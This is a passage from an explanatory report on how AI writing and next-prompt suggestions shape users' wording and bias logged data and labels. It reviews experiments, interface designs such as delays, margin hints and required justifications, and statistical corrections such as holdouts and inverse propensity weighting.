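Researchers also use text from earlier users to test new systems. In *ChaI-TeA*, Goren, Kalinsky and colleagues (2024) built a test of how well models complete messages to chatbots, using two collections of conversations that people had written without completions. They recognised that people may write differently when completions are available. But collecting new conversations from people using a completion system would bias the data towards that system and give similar ones an unfair advantage.

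In the coding example, a rival assistant that always suggests "Run the tests" matches what 60% of users want, but it would match 72% of the messages in the first log collected with suggestions. One that always suggests asking about the cause matches what 40% of users want, but it would match only 28% of those messages. A developer who used the log to choose between them would see a gap of 44 percentage points, when the true gap is 20.

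The same problem affects labels, which people attach to data so that researchers can train and test models. To save work, researchers often have a model propose the labels and ask people to check them. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this in a preregistered experiment with 410 people. The main task was to decide which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines or help from employers, appeared in each of 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

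Some participants saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's labels presented as "suggested tags", as "suggested tags from AI", or as options already highlighted. The suggestions didn't save time. People took 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although part of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. People with suggestions felt more confident, but they did about as well as those without on questions checking their understanding of the task.

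The majority chose 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when they worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they worked with them. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19 when people saw the plain list of suggested tags. Someone studying why New Yorkers got vaccinated would have called it the rarest personal motive without the suggestions, but tied for second most common with them.

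Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels to test the model that had suggested them. They measured its performance with a weighted version of the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that people also chose) with recall (the share of people's labels that the model found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels people chose without help and 0.79 against those they chose after seeing its suggestions. Meta's Llama 3.1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when people had seen Llama's suggestions, though neither model had improved between the two tests.

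The unaided labels may be wrong. People often disagreed, and someone choosing among 20 themes may overlook one that a suggestion would bring to mind. Some of the 15 additional uses of "basing decisions on data" could be correct, and experts who hadn't seen the suggestions could check them. But the score of 0.79 isn't an independent measure of GPT-4's accuracy, because GPT-4's suggestions influenced the labels it was scored against.

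Annotators who see the same suggestion will agree more often whether or not it is correct. Researchers usually take agreement as a sign that labels are reliable, so checking for it wouldn't expose this problem. Only 8% of GPT-4's labels were chosen by all five annotators when they worked unaided, compared with 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

### Text as evidence of what people think

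Written answers to survey questions raise a similar problem. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI-written paragraphs made people's views look more extreme. A pollster who coded those paragraphs would probably report a more divided public than one who coded what people had written themselves. Many of the writers preferred the AI versions, but their preference doesn't show which report would be more accurate.

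Hiemstra recounts that in 2010 a French appeals court ordered Google to stop completing the name of a distance-learning school with "arnaque", which roughly means "scam". Google argued that an algorithm had generated the completion from real searches, but the court still held the company responsible. Even if every search was real, no one could tell from the search log how many people had suspected a scam before Google suggested the word.

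### From people to models and back

In the coding example, much depends on whether suggestions change what people want or only what they send. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether a model trained on slightly biased answers could make other people's judgements more biased. Fifty people looked briefly at groups of 12 faces and said whether each group was on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

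The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on correct answers with 3% switched to "more sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points. When they trained it on random answers with the same slight bias, it classified every group as "more sad". This resembles the problem of the doctors and nurses, since a model with little other information is most accurate when it always gives the more common answer.

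New participants then judged 300 groups of faces. Each time, they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could change theirs. Before working with the network, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, even their first answers, given before they saw the network's, were "more sad" 56.3% of the time, rising to 61.4% in the last block of trials.

In other versions of the experiment, the answers came from people instead of the network, or the researchers misled participants about the answers' source. The table gives the rise in "more sad" answers, in percentage points.

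| Source of the answers | Participants thought it was AI | Participants thought it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Other people | 2.5 | 0.9 (not significant) |

Both the network's stronger bias and the belief that it was an AI seem to have made people copy it more.

In a second experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were moving to the right. After working with an algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points, they overstated it themselves by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 before. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. The two algorithms influenced people equally, but people thought the accurate one had influenced them more. In a third experiment, people saw pictures of "a financial manager" from the image generator Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed white men. They became more likely to pick a white man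 as the person most likely to be a financial manager, while people who saw abstract patterns did not.

Glickman and Sharot did not train a second network on the new participants' answers, so they showed each half of the loop but not how fast the effect would grow over several rounds. Their tasks also differ from writing. Participants in the first experiment saw an AI answer the same question hundreds of times, whereas a writer rarely sees the same suggestion so often. A search engine or coding assistant that makes similar suggestions every day is closer to the experiment. If the effect carries over, even the text that regular users type with suggestions switched off would reflect what they had learned from earlier suggestions.

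## Which interface designs leave more of the wording to the user?

Warning people about a slanted assistant didn't protect their opinions, so a designer who wants to leave more of the wording to the user has to change the interface itself. The change can come before a suggestion appears, when the program displays it, or when the user accepts it. Researchers have judged such designs by asking people whether the text feels like their own and by measuring what ended up in it, and the two methods don't always lead to the same conclusion.

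### Before the suggestion appears

The simplest design shows nothing until the user asks. Zhang and colleagues recommend this, with one button for requesting help and no automatic completions. Their experiment used this design, and people's sense of ownership still fell. Nobody in it got automatic suggestions, so it can't show whether asking made the drop smaller. People can still take a lot of text when they have to ask for it. In Qin, Chen and colleagues' experiment, people also requested their suggestions, and on average most of an essay was unedited AI text.

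The main drawback of showing suggestions only on request is that people forget help is available and miss suggestions they would have liked. *When to Show a Suggestion?* adds that programmers who have to ask need an accurate idea of what the system can do, and that asking can break their concentration. For next-prompt suggestions, though, a request would be a useful sign that the user probably has no next message in mind.

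A stricter design makes people try the task themselves first. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested a version of this with images, asking 197 people to diagnose a made-up disease by judging whether dark or light cells were more common in a picture. A simulated AI gave correct advice on most pictures but was always wrong about one type, with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones. People who first worked through 40 pictures alone misjudged 7% of that type. Once they received the advice, they misjudged 37%, the same rate as people who had it from the start. About four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

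Having just done the task well therefore gave people no protection. But they had worked unaided only on other pictures, and nobody had to commit to an answer about a picture before seeing the advice on it. An email program could get that commitment by asking for a rough draft of the email before it suggests any wording. This may not be enough over time, since Glickman and Sharot's participants answered before seeing the network's answer on every trial, and their first answers still drifted towards the network's.

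The results with text are more encouraging. In *Timing Matters*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to list arguments for a claim about health. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and half had to write three ideas of their own first. Those who started alone had ideas that overlapped less with the AI's (0.65 against 0.90 on a score based on shared words) and felt more ownership of them (4.99 against 3.97 out of 7). They took about 12 minutes instead of 10. Some of the lower overlap is automatic, because people can't copy from an AI they haven't seen yet. The experiment doesn't show whether the ideas they added once they could use GPT-4 were any more independent.

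Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tried to separate the effect of making an attempt from the effect of waiting. They asked 398 people to write a short essay on the four-day working week, most of them with a Gemini model from 2026. One group had an ordinary chatbot throughout. Two other groups started with a chatbot that acted as a tutor and avoided writing text for them. In the first tutor group, writers got the ordinary chatbot once their essay contained a position and a supporting claim. In the second, each writer got it after the same delay as a matched person in the first tutor group, regardless of their progress.

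| When the ordinary chatbot became available | Share of essay copied from AI | Essays with any copied text | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 47% | 71% | 23 minutes |
| After the writer's own argument | 27% | 47% | 28 minutes |
| After a matched delay | 25% | 38% | 28 minutes |
| Never (no AI at all) | – | – | 23 minutes |

The delay reduced copying as much as the required argument did. Of the 60 people whose delay ended before they submitted, 38 had not yet written a position and a supporting claim, and 16 had written nothing, so making an attempt doesn't seem to explain the reduction. The tutor may have reduced copying instead, since it received about four in five of the prompts in both groups. Another 34 people in the delay group never got the ordinary chatbot, partly because of a faulty timer. Su and colleagues also recruited that group later instead of assigning people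 to it at random.

The restrictions lowered the average amount of copied text mostly because fewer people copied at all. Those who did copy still took nearly as much as they did without the restrictions. Dividing the first column by the second shows that essays with any copied text took about 66%, 59% and 64% of their words from the AI.

People who had to write their own argument first reported more effort than those with the ordinary chatbot (5.15 against 4.47 out of 7), but not significantly more ownership. Writing first took an extra five minutes, but this group was faster in a second task, checking passages about the same sources without AI. They took 17 minutes, compared with 22 for the ordinary chatbot group and 20 for the delay group, and were about as accurate.

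### When the program displays it

Mozannar and colleagues worked out when a code suggestion is worth showing. Under their assumptions, a program should hide it if the probability that the programmer will accept it is below

P* = (time to check it + time spent waiting for it) / (time to write the code after rejecting it − time to edit it after accepting it)

If checking takes 3 seconds, waiting takes none, writing takes 20 and editing takes 5, the threshold is 3 / (20 − 5), or 20%. The researchers couldn't predict these times well, so they trained a model to predict acceptance and hid the suggestions that scored lowest.

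*When to Show a Suggestion?* tested a filter that hides suggestions programmers are likely to reject, using logs from 535 programmers who had seen about 169,000 Copilot suggestions. The filter could have hidden a quarter of the suggestions, and programmers had rejected about 95% of those. If it had hidden 53%, programmers had rejected 91% of the hidden suggestions, but the filter would also have removed about a fifth of the suggestions they accepted. The paper reports that hiding 53% would raise the acceptance rate from 22.5% to 45.6%, but its other figures imply about 38%. Nobody in the study used the filter while working, though GitHub has since added a minimal version to Copilot.

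Such a filter interrupts people less, but it probably does little to preserve their own wording, because it hides only the suggestions they would refuse and still shows those they would settle for. In the coding example, 72% of users accept "Run the tests", so the filter would show it every time, including to the people who wanted to know why the bug happened. In Arnold and colleagues' caption experiment, a similar filter didn't restore the unpredictable words that suggestions had displaced.

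Choosing suggestions by their predicted chance of acceptance can favor very short ones. Mozannar and colleagues used their model to score solutions to 164 programming problems, cut off at every possible point. When part of the solution was already in place, the highest-scoring suggestion for more than 60 problems stopped within the first fifth of the remaining text, often after one token. They consider this a flaw because each suggestion gives the programmer less help. But shorter suggestions also leave more of the code for the programmer to decide.

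Offering several suggestions with different meanings might help people find what they want to say. Smart Reply's designers tested this on live users, but they measured clicks rather than wording. Buschek and colleagues did measure wording, but they varied the number of phrases on offer, not how much the phrases differed in meaning. Their participants also took longer to write an email when offered six phrases than when offered one.

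A designer could also move some suggestions away from the cursor. A suggestion that finishes a word hardly affects what a letter is about, but the suggested phrase "leave teenagers short of sleep" changed the subject of the parent's letter. A note in the margin reading "Effect on sleep?" would raise the same point without supplying the rest of the sentence. The best evidence in this report for the proposal is indirect, because it comes from experiments that changed the form of the help as well as its position.

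### When the user accepts it

In one of those experiments, *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 students used GPT-4o in Microsoft Word to revise essays written for a college admissions test. In one version, the AI replied in a chat window with about 300 words at a time. In the other, it attached comments of about 29 words to particular passages, and the students made the changes themselves.

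When the task was to fix grammar, word choice and style, students changed 22.5% of the document with the chat window and 6.8% with comments. The average paste was 199 words from the chat and 35 from the comments. When the task was to improve the argument and structure, pastes were still shorter with comments, but the share of the document that changed did not differ significantly. Students felt more in control with comments and more like the main contributor, but they rated the work's mental demand at 81 out of 100, compared with 52 with the chat window. They were editing other people's essays, so the finding that comments preserve more of the existing text may not apply when people write from scratch.

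Arnold and Kim (2025), in *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing*, propose that users should have to take part throughout the writing. In one prototype, the user types the chatbot's answer, with three buttons offering the next word or short phrase. In their example, a Wikipedia editor who has asked for a more engaging introduction sees "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking", realises that none is what the article needs, and stops to think. The other prototype highlights places where an edit might help and shows a hint of a different direction, but the user has to write the change.

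They describe such designs with an amplification ratio:

amplification = information in the new text / information in the user's input

Pressing Tab to accept a ten-word sentence provides at most one bit of input. If the user chooses for each word whether to tap one of three buttons or type, those choices provide up to two bits each, or 20 in total, plus whatever the typed words add. Someone who taps the first button ten times provides almost nothing. Arnold and Kim acknowledge that people could still accept words quickly and uncritically. They have evaluated the two prototypes only informally, and found both too focused on local choices for larger revisions.

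Arnold found earlier that phrase suggestions make writing more predictable than single-word suggestions do, which partly supports having users accept suggestions one word at a time. This should weaken the influence of suggestions, though probably not remove it. It also takes longer, because users have more decisions to make.

Another way to slow people down is to make them explain each choice. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave 129 students eight AI suggestions for improving a proposal they had drafted. Four were sound, and four had a deliberate flaw, such as an invented theory. Students who only had to choose accepted 65% of the flawed suggestions, and those who also had to write a reason accepted 41%. Acceptance of the sound ones did not fall (81% against 86%). Among students who didn't accept everything, the median time to decide rose from about two minutes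 to five.

Making students accept or reject each suggestion individually made little difference by itself, as 31% accepted all eight, compared with 32% in another group that had an "accept all" option. The share was 16% when students were also asked for written reasons. Many of the reasons had little substance, such as "it's reasonable", so pausing to write may have mattered as much as explaining the decision.

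This design works best when the suggestion is wrong. The sentence about sleep was true and relevant, so the parent could easily justify it and still leave out the bus. It would be better to ask users whether the suggestion is what they wanted to say, but Tao and colleagues didn't test that.

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that make people stop and think before following an AI. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), stricter versions tend to improve decisions but be less pleasant to use.

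Joshi and Vogel (2026), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, instead made short prompts physically harder to send. People wrote prompts for short stories, which GPT-4.5 then generated. To send a short prompt, they had to hold down a button for up to a minute or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Longer prompts required less effort, and at 150 words the extra effort was gone. In a second experiment, with different people, whenever the writer paused, the program also showed a question in the corner of the text box, such as how the characters' relationship affects the story. The table gives medians, with ownership and effort on scales from 0 to 100.

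| How people sent the prompt | Words | Ownership | Effort | Words (with questions) | Ownership (with questions) | Effort (with questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary button | 15 | 28 | 4 | 19 | 40 | 10 |
| Holding the button | 35 | 41 | 20 | 155 | 59 | 50 |
| Moving the slider | 49 | 48 | 20 | 151 | 49 | 45 |

With both techniques, people wrote longer prompts and reported more ownership but also more frustration. Their stories also resembled the prompts more closely on an automatic measure. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The questions lengthened prompts by more than 100 words when sending took effort, but ownership was not significantly higher than in the first experiment. The medians of 155 and 151 words are close to the length at which the extra work disappeared, so some people were probably writing to reach it.

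The questions are also a second piece of evidence on keeping suggestions away from the cursor. They offered no text to accept, so people had to answer in their own words. Of the 30 participants, 24 appreciated the questions and four found them distracting or annoying. The penalty for short prompts would work badly in a coding assistant, because "Run the tests" is a complete instruction and the user would have to hold the button for about 59 seconds to send it.

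### What the studies measured

Felt ownership is a poor target for designers. In Joshi and Vogel's first experiment, it was more closely related to mental demand (a correlation of 0.50) than to prompt length (0.28), so a tiring interface could make people feel that a text is theirs without giving them more say in it. Conversely, Su and colleagues' restrictions cut copying by almost half without a significant change in felt ownership.

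Several of these studies measured how much people copied or changed, but few compared the result with what people write unaided. Su and colleagues made that comparison by converting essays into lists of numbers and scoring each one along the main direction in which the essays differed. Unaided essays averaged −0.12, and essays written entirely by the AI averaged 0.29. Essays averaged −0.01 when people had the ordinary chatbot from the start and −0.09 when they had to write their own argument first, so the restriction kept essays closer to unaided ones. But a position on such a scale is hard to interpret, and essays in all the groups with AI were about as varied as the unaided ones.

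*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) compared people's edited AI drafts with their unaided writing. The 81 participants chose tasks in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote some of the texts alone. For the others, they listed the details, received a draft from an OpenAI model and spent at least two minutes making it sound like themselves. Editing moved the drafts towards each person's style (an effect of 0.55 standard deviations), but the edited texts remained much closer to AI writing than to that person's unaided writing. Participants nevertheless thought the edited texts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone.

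### Edit first, or send at once?

Claude Code puts a suggested next prompt in the input box before the user sends it, while Qwen Code also lets the user send it by pressing Enter once. None of the studies above compares these two designs, but research on editing gives some idea of how their effects might differ.

Letting users edit suggestions would probably change only a minority of messages, since people in Buschek and colleagues' and Röttger and colleagues' experiments edited less than a quarter of the phrases or paragraphs they took from the AI. Suppose 100 users accept a next-prompt suggestion and 20 of them would edit it if they could. If one keystroke sends the suggestion, those 20 must either send it unedited or type the whole message. Fast typists might type it, since the messages are short, but others would send the suggestion even though it differs from what they wanted to say.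 Some users would also press Enter out of habit and send a suggestion they never read.

Letting users send a suggestion with one keystroke should therefore raise the acceptance rate and make messages more alike. It would also lose small additions that reveal a lot about what the user wants, such as "Run the tests, but first tell me why it broke". Inserting the suggestion as a draft requires one more key press, which is little effort when the next step is an agent changing files.

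An extra key can't help someone who forgot their own question while reading the suggestion. To help that person, the program would have to delay the suggestion. Su and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that a delay would leave more of the wording to the user, although their delay lasted minutes and came with a tutor. Fast typists would lose nothing from a pause of a few seconds after the assistant's answer, because they would already be typing.

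## Can data collected beside suggestions be corrected?

A better interface only changes what people write from then on. Companies already hold logs of messages people wrote beside suggestions, and are still collecting more. An analyst can correct some of this data, but mostly for questions about groups, such as what share of users wanted the assistant to run the tests. The best corrections also depend on decisions the developer made before collecting the data.

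### What a log has to hold

Provenance is a record of which characters the user typed, which came from a suggestion, and which the user edited after accepting them. To correct for exposure to suggestions, an analyst also needs to know every suggestion that appeared, including those the user didn't accept, and when it appeared. The log should also record the probability that the program would show a suggestion in each situation, which usually can't be worked out afterwards.

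*CoAuthor* (2022) presents a dataset that meets most of these requirements. According to Stanford's *What is CoAuthor?*, 63 people wrote 830 stories and 615 essays in an editor where pressing Tab brought up five suggestions from GPT-3. The editor recorded every insertion, cursor movement and set of suggestions with a timestamp, so researchers can replay a session exactly. Writers asked for suggestions about 12 times per session and accepted one 72.3% of the time, probably because they saw suggestions only when they wanted them. They still typed 72.6% of the text themselves. But GPT-3 was available in every session, so the dataset can't show what these people would have written alone.

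The developers' checklist for Qwen Code includes keystroke tracking and a ten-field event for suggestions, but doesn't name the fields. Qwen's *使用 OpenTelemetry 实现可观测性*, a Chinese-language guide to the tool's usage logs, lists four fields for each user message: its length, an identifier, the text and the type of login. None of these shows whether the text came from a suggestion, so an analyst would have to match messages to suggestion events, perhaps by session and time. For changes to files, the guide does separate lines the AI added from lines the user added. This logging is off by default.

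Even a complete log shows only what was on the screen. In *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing*, Li and Feit used recordings of people's eye movements to count the words for which someone checked the suggestions and picked none. An ordinary log can't distinguish those words from ones for which the person never looked at the suggestions. Li and Feit found only one available dataset that combines word suggestions with eye movements.

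The record of which text was suggested can also get separated from the text itself. Zhang and colleagues could track accepted text precisely in their logs, but in the finished document it looked the same as the writer's own. They leave it to future tools to mark accepted text in a way that lasts.

### Why deleting accepted text doesn't work

If the log reliably records which messages were accepted suggestions, a developer could delete those and keep what people typed. In the coding example, the 60% of users who want tests (A) all accept "Run the tests", as do 30% of those who want an explanation of the bug (B). Deletion would therefore leave only messages about the bug, as if nobody wanted tests. If half of the A users had typed their request instead, the cleaned log would contain 30 A messages for every 28 B messages, making A's share 52% instead of the true 60%. Suggestions usually match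 common intentions, so deletion removes common intentions more often than rare ones.

Deleting the text that writers accepted from suggestions doesn't remove all of the suggestions' influence. One film reviewer in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* rejected the suggestion "but the writing is also pretty good" and typed that the writing was weird. The reviewer took the topic from the suggestion but typed the whole sentence, so deletion would keep it.

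*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found in an experiment that answers written with AI suggestions were closer to those suggestions in vocabulary, structure and sentiment about particular points than answers written without AI. An analyst could use such measures to flag typed text as possibly influenced, but a sentence may resemble a suggestion because the model correctly predicted what the person was going to say.

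In the experiment on social media posts, Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the slanted assistants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestions, and about one in four people accepted none at all. A rule that deleted every sentence with accepted words would therefore keep nearly two thirds of the sentences, all by people who had been offered slanted suggestions. People who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so the rule would keep more of their sentences. That would shift the remaining data away from the assistant's side, while the suggestions' influence on what people typed themselves would shift it towards that side. The two errors might partly cancel out, but nobody could tell from the remaining text whether they did.

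Keeping suggestions that people edited doesn't solve the problem, because an edited AI draft is a poor sample of how the person writes. Baumler and colleagues found that people's edited AI drafts were closer in style to other participants' edited drafts than to their own unaided writing, by 1.14 standard deviations.

### Withholding suggestions at random

A holdout is a randomly chosen set of users or sessions that gets no suggestions. The same idea works for single messages. If the coding assistant withholds its suggestion from a random 5% of a million messages, the developer gets 50,000 messages that people wrote without one. The standard error, which measures how far the estimated share of A typically falls from the true share by chance, is

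√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0022

or about 0.2 percentage points. The other 950,000 messages give an estimate of 72%, which is 12 points too high, and collecting more of them wouldn't help.

This calculation treats every message as independent. Suppose the developer instead withholds all suggestions from some users, each of whom sends 20 messages, and the correlation between one user's messages is 0.2. The standard error is then about 0.5 points, which is still small. Rare requests are harder to measure. A request that makes up one message in a thousand would appear about 50 times in the holdout, so the standard error of its estimated share would be about 14% of the true share.

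A more serious problem is that people may carry habits from earlier suggestions into the holdout. Someone who sees "Run the tests" all day may type it when the box is empty. Glickman and Sharot's participants drifted towards the AI's judgements even in answers they gave before seeing the AI's. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) cites Yakura and others' evidence that exposure to language models shifts people's speech towards words typical of the models. But its own experiment found almost no effect on how similar students' essays were. Similarity within the AI group differed by only 0.003 from the control group's 0.788, and the effect was also near zero in a second session. That measure could miss a habit of using particular phrases, so it isn't clear how much habits would distort a holdout.

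A developer could measure how earlier suggestions affect unaided writing by never showing suggestions to a random group of new users and withholding them from a random sample of everyone else's messages. If the two sets of unaided messages differ, earlier suggestions are probably the reason. But the first group may still use other AI tools. In the essay experiment, a detector flagged 6.6% of the control group's text as AI-generated. The paper attributes this to some mixture of students using AI anyway, false alarms and students whose natural style resembles AI text.

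The right comparison also depends on the question. If suggestions have changed what some B users want, withholding a suggestion today can show what they want now, but not what they would have wanted without the earlier suggestions. Neither kind of holdout helps people who can't put their request into words, because it takes away a suggestion that might have expressed it for them.

### Weighting messages by their chance of having no suggestion

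A developer may withhold suggestions more often in some situations than in others. The messages without suggestions then don't represent all messages, but inverse propensity weighting can correct for this:

estimated share of A = Σ(aᵢ / eᵢ) / Σ(1 / eᵢ)

Both sums cover only the messages that people wrote without a suggestion. For message *i*, aᵢ is 1 for an A message and 0 for a B message, and eᵢ is the probability that the program would show no suggestion in that situation. If the program shows no suggestion one time in ten, each message written without one counts ten times, because it also represents nine that had a suggestion.

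For example, suppose half of a million messages follow a bug fix and the other half follow something else.

| | After a bug fix | After anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Share of users who want A | 80% | 40% |
| Chance of no suggestion | 10% | 50% |
| Messages without a suggestion | 50,000 | 250,000 |
| A messages among them | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Weight of each message | 10 | 2 |

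Counting the unaided messages equally gives 140,000 / 300,000, or 47% A. Weighting them gives 600,000 / 1,000,000, which is the correct 60%.

The method fails wherever the program always shows a suggestion, because there are no unaided messages to weight. This could easily happen with next-prompt suggestions. According to its documentation, Qwen Code generates a suggestion only when the model has responded at least twice, the latest response has no errors, no confirmation is pending and the tool isn't in planning mode. Messages without suggestions therefore come largely from the start of conversations, from planning and from moments when something has gone wrong. Weighting the messages people write after an error can't show what they would ask unaided after a success.

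Some messages that meet all these conditions will still have no suggestion, but the reasons aren't random. Qwen Code's filter blocks "thanks", so a suggestion is more likely to be missing when the model predicts that the user will say thanks. Suggestions also take about 300 milliseconds to appear, so people who start typing at once never see them, and those people probably know what they want to ask. Claude Code shows fewer suggestions to people who leave many unused. To make weighting work, a developer would have to withhold a few suggestions at random in every kind of situation and record the probability of withholding each time.

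Very small probabilities also make the estimate unstable. If the program withholds only one suggestion in a hundred, each unaided message counts a hundred times, so a few unusual messages can change the estimate a lot. Analysts can cap these weights, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some bias.

### Working back from the acceptance rate

If the program never withheld a suggestion, an analyst may still be able to work backwards from the log. Let *a* be the true share of users who want A, and *r* the share of B users who accept the suggestion. The share of A messages in the log is then *s* = *a* + *r*(1 − *a*), which gives

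a = (s − r) / (1 − r) = (0.72 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.6

This inversion assumes that every A user sends A, that the suggestion changes nobody's mind, and that the analyst knows *r*. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because B users who accept the suggestion look the same as A users in the log. Without knowing *r*, the analyst can say only that the true share of A is between 0% and 72%. If *r* is 0.2, the true share is 65%, and if *r* is 0.4, it is 53%.

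A holdout would reveal *r*, but it would also reveal the share of A directly. The inversion is therefore most useful when a developer ran a holdout once and wants to correct logs from other periods, though *r* may have changed between them. In the retraining example, *r* rises from 30% to 36% in the second round, when A makes up 74.4% of the log. Correcting that log with the old rate puts the share of A at 63% instead of 60%.

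Acceptance also varies between people. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* found that accepted suggestions tended to come from developers and projects with higher past acceptance rates. A company-wide rate could therefore be badly wrong for one team.

Even with the right rate, the inversion recovers the group's share, not what each user meant. A developer could restore the 60/40 balance in the training data by counting each B message about 1.43 times and each A message 0.83 times, but one in six A messages would still misrepresent its sender. The extra weight would also go to B users who cared enough to type their question, and their questions may differ from those of B users who sent an A message instead.

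### Judging completions by their results

In search, clicking on a result or buying something gives another clue to what people wanted. *Counterfactual Learning To Rank for Utility-Maximizing Query Autocompletion* (Block, Kidambi and colleagues, 2022) uses this clue to rank completions by the results they lead to. Most systems learn to predict which query people will write or choose, treating that query as the right answer, but Block and colleagues don't assume that users write the best query.

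Suppose a shopper searches for something and clicks on the fifth product in the results. The developer can run a different query through the same search engine to see where it would have placed that product. The method assumes that people's chance of noticing a product depends only on its position, and that the developer knows how. If the chance is proportional to 1/position, a query that puts the product second has a value of

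(1/2) / (1/5) = 2.5

relative to the shopper's own query. One that puts it tenth has a value of 0.5, and one that doesn't return it at all has a value of 0. Dividing by the chance of noticing the original result is another use of inverse propensity weighting.

In a test with simulated clicks on Amazon products, the method's top completion had an average value of 1.297, compared with 1 for the query in the log. When the researchers trained the method without correcting for position, the value was 1.200. When they gave it the wrong rule for how position affects attention, it still scored at least 1.192. With data from an online shop, the value was 1.979, so the estimated chance of finding the product was about twice as high as with the shopper's own query. Choosing the best available query every time would have given 3.890. These are estimates from logs, and no live shoppers used the completions.

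Suggested queries in the log do less harm here, as long as the click shows what the person wanted. But if a completion turns a search for a medicine into a search for its side effects, and the person then clicks on an article about side effects, the method counts that as a success. It also misses cases where a query finds a better product that the original search never returned, because nobody could click on it. Next-prompt suggestions are harder to judge this way, because a developer could run a different request through the assistant but wouldn't know how the user would have reacted to the answer.

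### Completions from link text

A search engine can also avoid the feedback loop by using link text, as Hiemstra did. The table adds to the scores given earlier. The best possible score is 1.

| Typed so far | Query log | Link text |
|---|---|---|
| 3 characters | 0.135 | 0.066 |
| 1 word | 0.271 | 0.251 |
| 3 words | 0.365 | 0.440 |
| 5 words | 0.366 | 0.443 |

The comparison isn't quite even. The links supplied about 14 times as many different completions as the log, which may explain part of their advantage on longer queries. But the links came from a crawl made almost three years after the searches, which probably put them at a disadvantage.

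This approach needs no record of which suggestions people saw and no random withholding of suggestions, but it replaces the query log rather than correcting it. Link text reflects how authors describe web pages, which can differ from what searchers want to know. Many authors also now write with AI, so link text from a new crawl would be less independent of suggestions than link text from 2009. Hiemstra kept only link texts that occurred at least 15 times, and proposes improving the selection with spam scores and measures of a page's importance.

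A coding assistant might learn to suggest next prompts from the requests that programmers write to each other in bug reports and code reviews. Those requests would be less affected by the assistant's suggestions, but people may ask a colleague for different things than they ask a machine.
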